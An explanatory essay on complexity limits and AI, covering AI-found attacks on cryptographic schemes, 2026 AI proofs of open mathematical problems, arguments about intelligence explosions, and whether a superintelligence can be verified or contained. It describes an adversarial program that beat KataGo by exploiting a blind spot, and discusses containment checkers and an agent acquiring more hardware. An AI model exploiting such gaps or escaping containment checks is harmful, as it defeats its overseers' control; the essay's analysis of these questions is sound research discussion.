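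AI systems have already found attacks on particular cryptographic schemes. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos, which the cryptographer Matthew Green describes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The first is on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was evaluating as a possible standard. It used known lattice techniques and took HAWK out of the competition, according to the newsletter zkSecurity. The second is on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. It is 200 to 1,000 times faster than earlier attacks on weakened AES but has minimal immediate effects, according to Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption*.

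Green thought the timing was good because organisations are still moving from RSA and elliptic curves to new systems, and attacks by AI could show which of the new systems deserve confidence (quoted in Willison, 2026). AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out that breaking one algorithm is much easier than showing that every relevant algorithm is breakable.

Some results may be secret. On 25 November 2026 Aaronson wrote, citing several reliable sources, that he was "virtually certain" AI laboratories had unpublished cryptographic "bombshells". Axios reported this in an article that Ya Libnan reposted as *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026). Aaronson may have meant the quantum algorithm for module lattices that Anthropic released a few days later. His statement is second-hand evidence and doesn't show that any particular system is unsafe. The Polish broadcaster RMF24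 reported that there was no public confirmation that an AI model had broken widely used encryption.

### Testing a claim that a task is intractable

Three questions help in judging a claim that a task is intractable:

- Does the claim cover the instances that will actually arise, or only the worst ones?
- Does it still hold if a good answer will do instead of the best one?
- How well do the available methods work when an opponent chooses the instance?

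| Task | Instances | Answer needed | Does an opponent choose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning deliveries | Real road maps | Within about 1% | No | Routine |
| Certifying the Swedish tour | One map | Exact | No | About 85 processor-years |
| Checking a chip design | Structured formulas | Exact | No | Often feasible |
| Winning at Go | Positions that arise in play | Better than the opponent's moves | Partly | Superhuman, with exploitable gaps |
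| Finding an AES key | Random keys | Exact | Yes, the cipher's designers | No practical attack known |

How well a Go program plays can depend heavily on its opponent. KataGo, for example, plays at a superhuman level against ordinary opponents. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to find its weaknesses, and later versions beat it in more than 97% of games. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring in turn. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help. Developers then trained KataGo to resist the attack, but in 2024 researchers found new strategies that still beat it.

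## How quickly proofs and algorithms can be discovered

Looking for a proof is a computation, so complexity theory applies to it. The theory's results for proof search in general are discouraging, but AI systems proved hundreds of open conjectures in autumn 2026, often within hours.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In a March 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how hard it is to decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols (Gödel 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*). He wrote φ(n) for the number of steps the best possible machine needs on the hardest formula.

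The obvious method is to try all N strings of n symbols. Gödel thought it quite possible that φ(n) grows only as kn or kn², for some constant k. That would cut the work from N trials to about log N or (log N)² steps, and he knew of other problems with savings that large. If so, machines could do all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. A mathematician would set n so high that, if the machine found nothing, "there would be no point in thinking further about the problem".

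Gödel's problem is NP-complete, so φ(n) grows polynomially if and only if P equals NP. Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* (2010) describes Gödel's letter as arguably the first statement of the P versus NP question. The letter came to light only around 1989, long after Cook and Levin had founded the subject without knowing about it.

Gödel also wondered how much faster than trial and error a machine could test whether a number is prime. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena answered this in 2004 with an algorithm that is faster by about as much as Gödel had hoped. For φ(n), he gave only a very weak lower bound, kn. The editors of Gödel's letter report that Samuel Buss presented a proof of this bound in 1992.

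### Short statements with enormous proofs

If proofs can be any length, no algorithm can decide whether a given statement has one. Turing showed in 1936 that there is "no general process" for this, as quoted in *godels lost letter* (2009). In a sound system, the statement "program p halts" has a proof exactly when p halts, because a record of the run is a proof and false statements have none. An algorithm that could decide provability could therefore solve the halting problem.

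A machine that lists proofs in order of length will eventually find a proof of any provable statement. But there is no general way to tell when to stop searching, because no computable function of a statement's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. If one did, the machine could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every proof up to that bound, which is impossible. So some theorems of n symbols have no proof shorter than 2ⁿ symbols, and some have none shorter than an exponential tower of n twos.

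The length also depends on the axioms. Gödel's speed-up theorem, also from 1936, shows that a stronger system can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function. The following statement, S, illustrates how a new axiom can do this:

S: "S has no proof in ZF with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

Gödel's methods make it possible to write a statement S in the language of ZF that means "S has no proof in ZF with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If S had a proof that short, S would be false, and checking the proof within ZF would show this, so ZF would prove both S and its negation. If ZF is consistent, S is therefore true, and any proof of it in ZF has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. S can be proved in ZF by going through all the shorter candidates and confirming that none of them proves S. But the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few to write out the proof even at one symbol per atom.

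Adding the axiom that ZF is consistent reduces the proof to the argument in the last paragraph. Running a million times faster would barely help a machine confined to ZF, while one that used the new axiom could finish the proof at once.

### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it got a publishable result on about 9.3% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the families as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. About 234 are full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems tried.

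The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The three-hour average excludes failed attempts. If those also took three hours each, the model used about 32 hours of computing per result.

OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model couldn't solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't check whether those problems cluster in particular fields. The model also failed on them after a fairly small effort. Nearly all the successes came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

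The success rate depends heavily on the list of problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The most important problems were not the hardest for the model. The release covers 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest in all of mathematics. Even if the model tried all 500, that is a success rate of 18%, about twice its overall rate.

One of the October results is a limit on computation. Since 1970 mathematicians have known that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The model proved the same for solutions in fractions, in a 62-page paper that relies on two other papers in the release.

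### Larger searches

OpenAI used a much larger search for the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that a typical October result took 1 to 20 million tokens, so Navier–Stokes took at least 6,500 times as many.

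If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, they did about 100 agent-years of work in less than four days. Much of the search must therefore have been parallelizable, like an exhaustive search and unlike repeated squaring.

The 88 hours may understate the work behind the proof. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI models, and that OpenAI launched its effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies, according to *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026). Even a rumour can speed up a search by suggesting that the effort is worth making.

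| Result | Years open | The search that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Typical result of 6 October | Varies | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | 17 | First full proof on the third day of a run |
| Navier–Stokes problem | About 90 | 88 hours with about 10,000 agents |
| Riemann hypothesis | 167 | About six weeks by Alpöge and Claude |

The times in the last column exclude model training, which can also be short. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI began training the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August, eight days before it found the proof, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 other open problems. Enter.co reports that an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis on 16 October and that the company had checked the proof in Lean by the next day.

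### Linear programming and the Hirsch conjecture

On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to two open problems in linear programming. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimisation. Linear programming, the method used for the lower bound on the Swedish tour, finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum, such as a factory's profit, when the unknowns must obey inequalities, such as limits on materials.

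The points that obey all the inequalities form a polyhedron, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. If there is a best value, it can usually be found at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at one corner and moves along edges to better ones. It is fast in practice, but the common versions can take exponentially many steps on specially built examples.

In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that a path of at most n − d edges connects any two corners of a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, in 43 dimensions. This left open a weaker conjecture, that the distance is at most some polynomial in n and d. OpenAI's model disproved this as well, and Lean has confirmed the proof. Therefore, even a simplex method that always chose the best edge would need more than polynomially many steps on some polyhedra.

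The other result is a fast algorithm for the same problem. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programming is in P, but the number of arithmetic steps in his method grows with the number of digits in the input. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means that the limit on its arithmetic steps depends only on the number of unknowns and inequalities. The limit is the same whether the input numbers have ten digits or ten thousand, though each step takes longer with longer numbers.

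The two results are compatible because the Hirsch result limits only methods that walk along edges. The algorithm solves linear programming without doing so, which shows that the limit doesn't apply to the problem itself.

### Why these problems gave way

No theorem had shown that any of these discoveries would be hard. Even a proof that P and NP differ would limit only proof search in general, and the search for any one of these proofs could still be short if a proof of manageable length existed and something guided the search towards it.

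A search for a proof needs extremely good guidance. At 3,000 characters per page, a 62-page paper has about 186,000 characters. With 50 possible characters, there are about 10³¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ texts of that length, and a model that writes 20 million tokens can explore almost none of them. The model succeeds by using the structure of mathematical problems, as a SAT solver uses the structure of chip designs. Known theorems and techniques help it choose which steps to try.

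Many of the proofs seem to combine existing ideas. For example, OpenAI's 199-page October paper on the Riemann zeta function shows that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Specialists had not expected anyone to get so far without proving the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for this problem, which needed more than the standard three hours.

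A single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. Most of the rest are general proofs, so a lucky search for counterexamples can't explain the release.

The 372 solved problems are also a selected group, because each had a proof or a counterexample that the model could find. The other 3,600 or so may include some that need only a longer search, some that need a new idea, and some that the standard axioms can't settle. A failed search doesn't show which kind a problem is.

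### Elliptic curves of high rank

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. On some curves, all solutions where x and y are fractions follow from a few starting points by a simple geometric construction. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed, ignoring a finite number of exceptional solutions. Most elliptic curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether the rank can be arbitrarily large.

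Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. Eighteen years later, in 2024, he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days of each other, as Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* describes. They asked Claude for the coefficients of a curve and the x-coordinates of 30 independent points, which a computer can check easily. By November the record was 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

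Most of this progress came from searching more curves. Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist, estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ of them, roughly the number of possible 63-bit keys. They found thousands of curves of rank at least 30 or 31, but only three of rank at least 32. If curves that break the record are another thousand times rarer, searching a thousand times faster would raise the record by only one.

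The records also still depend on a human idea. All the new curves come from the technique Elkies used in 2006, which slices a suitable surface into many curves that tend to have high rank. Starting in August, Li found several other useful surfaces, after decades in which only Elkies's had worked. Epoch AI, which set rank 30 as a challenge for AI in *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, had hoped that a solution would come from a useful new idea.

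The main obstacle to the next record is the amount of computation the search takes, but search alone can't settle whether ranks have a limit, which needs a new idea. Finding a curve of rank 40 wouldn't show whether one of rank 41 exists, and failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists. A proof that ranks are unlimited would need a way to construct curves of any rank. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, had half-expected some secret method of this kind to produce new records every week, but he now sees "not even a hint of such a method being known to anyone".

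### The remaining Millennium problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, before AI systems were used on the problems. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were solved in 2026. P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem remain unsolved.

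In September, OpenAI had its agents attempt every Millennium problem then open. They wrote about 300 billion tokens in total, about 170 billion of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. The search settled no other Millennium problem, but two months later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. A failed attempt in September was therefore poor evidence that a problem would stay open for long.

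OpenAI's models have since made progress on parts of the remaining problems. In October they proved the Hodge conjecture, which concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations, for a class of these shapes called CM abelian varieties. Later that month they proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, a simplified theory of nuclear forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. The other half of that problem is to show that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. These results show that existing methods can solve parts of the problems, but not whether more search with the same methods would solve the rest.

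The case that a new idea is needed is strongest for P versus NP. The relativisation, natural proofs and algebrisation barriers rule out whole families of arguments, so more effort on those arguments would be wasted. No comparable theorems stood in the way of the October results.

### What a computer check establishes

Proofs that arrive within hours still have to be checked. Lean can check that each formal step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, but people must still check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Szeider made this point about the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Lean also can't establish whether a result is new or important.

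Checking a theorem's statement is much less work than reading its proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains that a file for OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 lists twelve main theorems and the axioms each one uses, so a reader can inspect twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The formal statement of the theorem about the zeta function is nine lines long. It uses the function's definition from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for a misleading formulation.

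Proofs can be far too long for people to read. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about two and a half days for the 73,000 lines of Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, and about 590 days for the 17 million lines for the Riemann hypothesis. Formal proofs are long partly because they spell out steps that a mathematician would skip and because they often have to build up background theory first.

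Formalisation was slower than discovery for many October results. Only 127 of the 372 had formal code at release, though the share rose to about 42% within days. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one proof and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that the withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Unchecked results are particularly risky when later results depend on them, as the theorem about solutions in fractions does.

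### How long understanding takes

Checking the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in Lean took about a day. Three experts then spent ten days making the proof readable, and at the time of release no person had gone through all of it, GeekWeek reported. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one step can save no more than the time that step takes. If the search for the proof took an hour, making it a thousand times faster would shorten the whole process by less than 1%.

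Understanding the October papers will probably take much longer. Many run to more than 100 pages, and Hindustan Times expects mathematicians to need years to work out what the release achieved. Information Age describes an expert who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. But within days of the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, other researchers had published a shorter proof.

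This delay doesn't have to hold up every further discovery. Four other papers in the October release already cite the zeta function result, and a program can use a theorem that Lean has checked even if no one understands why it is true. But people who want to choose the next questions or apply a method elsewhere need to know how the proof works. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that using open problems to test AI models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter.

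Impagliazzo told AFP that the same researchers used to both solve problems and do the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining the solutions. He expects AI to do most of the solving now and people to do the rest, but only "until next year, when AI progresses further", according to The Standard. He thinks the reasoning behind a solution is often worth more than the solution. OpenAI has released summaries of its model's reasoning for ten of the 372 October results.

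## Whether these limits constrain a superhuman reasoner

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a more capable successor, which could build another, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Some writers have used complexity theory to argue that such an explosion would soon stall. Others have claimed to prove that machines can't learn human-like intelligence, or that nobody could verify how an advanced AI would behave. Many of these arguments apply correct theorems to cases the theorems don't cover.

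### Naam's argument from steep costs

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, compares designing a mind to simulating molecules. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but chemists still rely on approximations, and even the fastest of these take about N² steps for a system of size N. If the difficulty of designing intelligence grows at the same rate, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only a 19% improvement, and no later AI in the series would be more than twice as intelligent as the first.

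These figures follow from four premises, most of which Naam leaves unstated:

1. Designing a mind with twice the intelligence takes four times as much work.
2. A mind with twice the intelligence does design work twice as fast.
3. Every design project takes the same time and uses the same hardware.
4. Every project starts from scratch.

Suppose a human team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2, and an AI's intelligence grows with the square root of the work put into building it. An AI of intelligence I does I times as much work as the team did, so its successor has an intelligence of 2√I. The intelligence of successive AIs levels off at 4, because 2√4 = 4.

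In a later post, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam suggested that the work needed might even grow exponentially with intelligence. If each extra unit of intelligence doubles the work, an AI of intelligence I produces a successor of intelligence 2 + log₂ I, and intelligence also levels off at 4 over successive generations. The table compares these cases with ones where each AI adds to its predecessors' work instead of starting again.

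| AI | Proportional cost, from scratch | Squared cost, from scratch | Exponential cost, from scratch | Squared cost, reusing work | Exponential cost, reusing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 2.83 | 3 | 3.46 | 3.58 |
| Third | 8 | 3.36 | 3.58 | 5.08 | 4.72 |
| Fourth | 16 | 3.67 | 3.84 | 6.80 | 5.50 |
| Fifth | 32 | 3.83 | 3.94 | 8.57 | 6.07 |
| Upper limit | None | 4 | 4 | None | None |

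The ceiling disappears once the AIs reuse earlier work, even if the effort required grows exponentially with intelligence, but growth is still slow. Each project eventually adds about 2 units of intelligence if the effort grows with the square of intelligence, and less and less if it grows exponentially.

The premise about hardware matters just as much. Suppose the available computing power doubles for each project. If the work required grows with the square of intelligence, an AI doubles its intelligence every time, even starting from scratch. If the work grows exponentially with intelligence, the AI eventually gains a little more than one unit per project. Naam's model therefore gives a good reason to doubt a sudden explosion on fixed hardware, but it doesn't show that intelligence would stop rising.

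### Gwern's reply

Gwern sets out the steps that lead from hard problems to the conclusion that AI will have only small effects. The argument needs all of the following to be true:

- Most of the tasks that matter belong to hard complexity classes.
- Any agent can solve such tasks only at small sizes, so the best agent handles instances only slightly larger than its rivals can.
- Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
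- Slightly greater rewards have only small effects in the long run.
- If each AI has a small effect, so do all of them together.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from these premises but thinks most of them are questionable or false.

Real tasks rarely require exact answers to the hardest instances. One planning program solved a satisfiability formula with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds without undoing a single guess. People can also change a task to suit a machine. For example, a warehouse robot doesn't need to see as well as a person if barcodes on the floor mark its location.

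Complexity classes ignore constant factors, so agents that face the same growth rate can still differ enormously in speed. Better code and specialised chips can make a program run many times faster. Such speedups help a lot with polynomial tasks but little with exhaustive search, where even a large speedup lets the program handle only a few more variables in the same time.

Any limit on computation also applies to human brains, so it can't by itself keep AI from overtaking people. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" through evolution. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued that some mathematical problems are so hard that people would never run out of work on them, but he also noted that programs already played chess and Go at a superhuman level. Gwern points out that those games are computationally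 hard too, so they undermine Myhrvold's argument.

In a contest, a modest advantage can decide the result. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If every game ended in a win or a loss, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages can also build up over time, as an extra 1% annual return does for an investor.

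This reply depends on the task, though, because being slightly faster can win a runner the whole prize, while a slightly better weather forecast is only slightly more useful.

Finally, an AI could have large effects without solving larger problems than people do. It takes more than 15 years to train a world-class Go player, but anyone with the hardware can copy a Go program immediately. Even minds no better than human ones could change the economy if billions of copies were running. Gwern also objects to Naam's assumption of fixed hardware, since a capable agent can acquire more.

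Evolution offers a rough precedent. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. The additional neurons probably brought diminishing returns, but people still reached the Moon. This suggests that added intelligence can have enormous effects despite diminishing returns. Evolution took millions of years, though, so it doesn't show how fast such gains could come.

### What steep costs would look like

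Whether gains in intelligence require exponentially more resources depends partly on how people measure intelligence. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point increase in a player's lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), chess programs have improved roughly linearly in rating, which means exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

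A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, considers what would happen if designing machines resembled chess in this way. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence grows roughly as T log T over time T, barely faster than linearly. But a slow rise on a logarithmic scale can still have large effects. Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources behind it, but that its social and economic value grows super-exponentially. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, quotes Altman and objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in equal steps.

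Recent models avoid this problem by measuring efficiency, the amount of research an AI can do with a given amount of computing power. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives the following equation for efficiency A on fixed hardware:

growth rate of A = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here k is a constant. λ describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Efficiency grows exponentially if λ and β are equal, faster than exponentially if λ is larger, and slower if β is larger.

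*Why AI may not foom* describes each improvement by the factor by which it multiplies performance and the difficulty of making it. Growth speeds up only if difficulty rises by a smaller factor than performance does. Suppose every improvement makes an AI 10% better at research. If each is 5% harder to make than the last, it takes about 4.5% less time, and if each is 15% harder, it takes about 4.5% more.

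Naam cites Intel as evidence that self-improvement doesn't take off. Intel uses its own processors to design better ones, but the time needed to double performance has stayed roughly constant. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, that is roughly 15% more researchers per doubling. If each doubling had also made Intel's engineers think twice as fast, they would have outpaced the rising difficulty. Their thinking didn't speed up, so Intel's record is weak evidence about a company whose researchers are AI systems. But chip making also needs factories and money, which faster thinking wouldn't supply at the same rate.

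Even when λ is larger than β, growth can't become infinite. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can start work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time and proves that growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. In an early model by Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next one year, then six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If a cycle could never take less than a month, at most 12 would fit into a year, though efficiency could still grow faster than exponentially.

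The best evidence that AI improvements get steeply harder would be an AI company's records showing that, on fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency took more than twice as much research as the one before. According to Wright and Aguirre (2026), the evaluation group METR reported that AI was doubling the speed of Anthropic's research. This shows that AI already helps with AI research, but not how quickly further improvements get harder.

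### Quantum computers and superintelligence

Some futurists expected quantum computers to bring about superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds. Nick Bostrom linked the two in 1998. One argument against this relies on computability. Quantum computers can solve only problems that ordinary computers could eventually solve, and physics limits the power of both. By this argument, if superintelligence needs more computing power than ordinary machines can supply, quantum computers won't provide it.

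The claim about computability is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because it depends on how much time and memory a task takes. By the same reasoning, no computer built since the 1950s could have contributed to AI, because an early machine with enough time and memory could run the same programs. Gwern makes a similar point about an ant, which might understand human civilisation if it had billions of years and galaxies of notebooks, but no such ant will ever exist.

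Quantum computers look unlikely to make a reasoner superhuman, because their known exponential advantages apply to too few of the tasks that reasoning involves. A superhuman reasoner would probably find a quantum computer more useful as a laboratory instrument, for example to study catalysts.

### A theorem about learning from data

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published a theorem that, they argued, shows it is infeasible to create human-like intelligence by learning from data. They imagine an engineer who can collect examples of how people behave in different situations and use any learning method that runs in polynomial time. The engineer wants a program of limited size that chooses suitable behaviour at least slightly more often than random guessing would. The theorem is that no such method always succeeds, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete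 problems in polynomial time.

The proof is a reduction from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be NP-hard. Each instance is a source of random examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no label. Either a short program predicts every label correctly, or no program of similar length does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to determine which. Someone with the supposed learning method could do this by running it on the examples and testing whether the resulting program beat chance.

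The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The proof needs a method that works for every possible source, including the artificial ones in Hirahara's problem. Human behaviour is a much more specific source, and nobody has shown that it is one of the hard ones. Guerzhoy said that to repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that every real learning system favours some patterns over others.

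The theorem rules out a universal learning method, but AI developers don't need one. The reduction doesn't depend on the examples being about people. If they were correctly labelled pictures of handwritten digits, the same argument would suggest that no program could learn to read digits, but programs have done so for decades. Language models also predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, so at least this part of human behaviour isn't one of the hard cases.

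### Tasks that take more computation than one token

In 2025 Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka argued that language models can't carry out tasks above a certain complexity or reliably check their results. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a limited amount of computation. A model with 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, performs roughly 6 billion operations per token, plus a smaller amount that grows with the length of the text. For a text of N tokens, the total grows at most as N². If a prompt describes a task that takes many more steps than this total allows, such as solving generalised chess on a large board, the model can't have done the work by the time it starts to answer.

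This limits answers given without any working. The model's structure imposes a stricter limit. Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, and the calculations within a layer happen in parallel. Theorists have shown that, with numbers of ordinary precision, a single pass can solve only problems in NC, the class of highly parallelisable problems. It therefore can't solve the circuit value problem in general unless every problem in P is highly parallelisable.

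Written reasoning removes this restriction. A model makes another pass for every token it writes, and each pass can use everything written so far, so the text serves as memory. To evaluate a circuit, the model can write down each gate's value in turn. Each step is easy, and the number of steps can grow with the circuit. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that an idealised model allowed a polynomial number of such steps can solve exactly the problems in P.

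Sikka and Sikka object that models' token budgets are too small for complex tasks, and that the basic operation stays the same. But the budget depends on how much a developer will spend, and OpenAI's was very large when it searched for the Navier–Stokes proof.

External tools add more computation. A model can write a ten-line program that could run for trillions of steps in an hour on an ordinary computer, without the model writing another token. It can also use Lean to check a proof instead of relying on its own judgment. Written reasoning and tools can't make an exponential problem polynomial, but neither can any other machine.

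### Rice's theorem and the verification of AI

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used a closely related argument to conclude that nobody could guarantee that a superintelligence would stay contained. If a checker could always tell whether a program would harm people, anyone could use it to solve the halting problem.

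The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that has to be right about every possible program. Developers choose which programs to run, so they can use a checker that answers either "safe" or "don't know", and refuse to run anything it can't prove safe. They would reject some harmless programs, but the checker could be right every time it answered "safe".

Programmers can also write software in a way that makes it easier to prove correct. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. Its programmers wrote about 8,700 lines of C, avoiding features that would have made the proof harder. Some programming languages go further and allow only loops with a fixed limit, so every program halts.

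Neural networks are much harder to verify, mainly because of the amount of computation required rather than undecidability. One pass through a network performs a fixed number of operations on numbers of limited precision. If the input has a maximum length, there are finitely many inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. But Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. Questions about an agent that can run forever may be undecidable, but questions about its behaviour within a fixed number of steps are decidable if its possible inputs are also limited.

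There is also no formal definition of harm for a checker to use. Developers can avoid part of this difficulty by verifying a small program around the network. For example, they could prove that a payment system never sends more than $1,000 without a person's approval, whatever the network outputs. That proof would not rule out other harms, such as bad advice from the network.

### Experiments, data and hardware

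People who expect slower progress in AI often cite limits that no theorem establishes. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what Erdil calls a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed amount of hardware and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. The improvements build on each other until perhaps ten years of progress takes six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027,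 and that weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. One chapter of an earlier interview with Patel was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

Experiments could limit how much research gains from faster thinking. By Amdahl's law, if experiments take 40% of a project's time, the project would run only 2.5 times as fast even if AI did everything else instantly. Small experiments can also miss ideas that help only at large scale. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (Forethought, 2026) raises this problem for automated researchers with small budgets. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a technique makes a training run of 10²⁰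 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations 4 times as efficient.

Training runs have grown over the years, so some past efficiency gains may have depended on larger runs and wouldn't continue on fixed hardware. Davidson thinks this counts against a software-only explosion, but guesses that the effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months.

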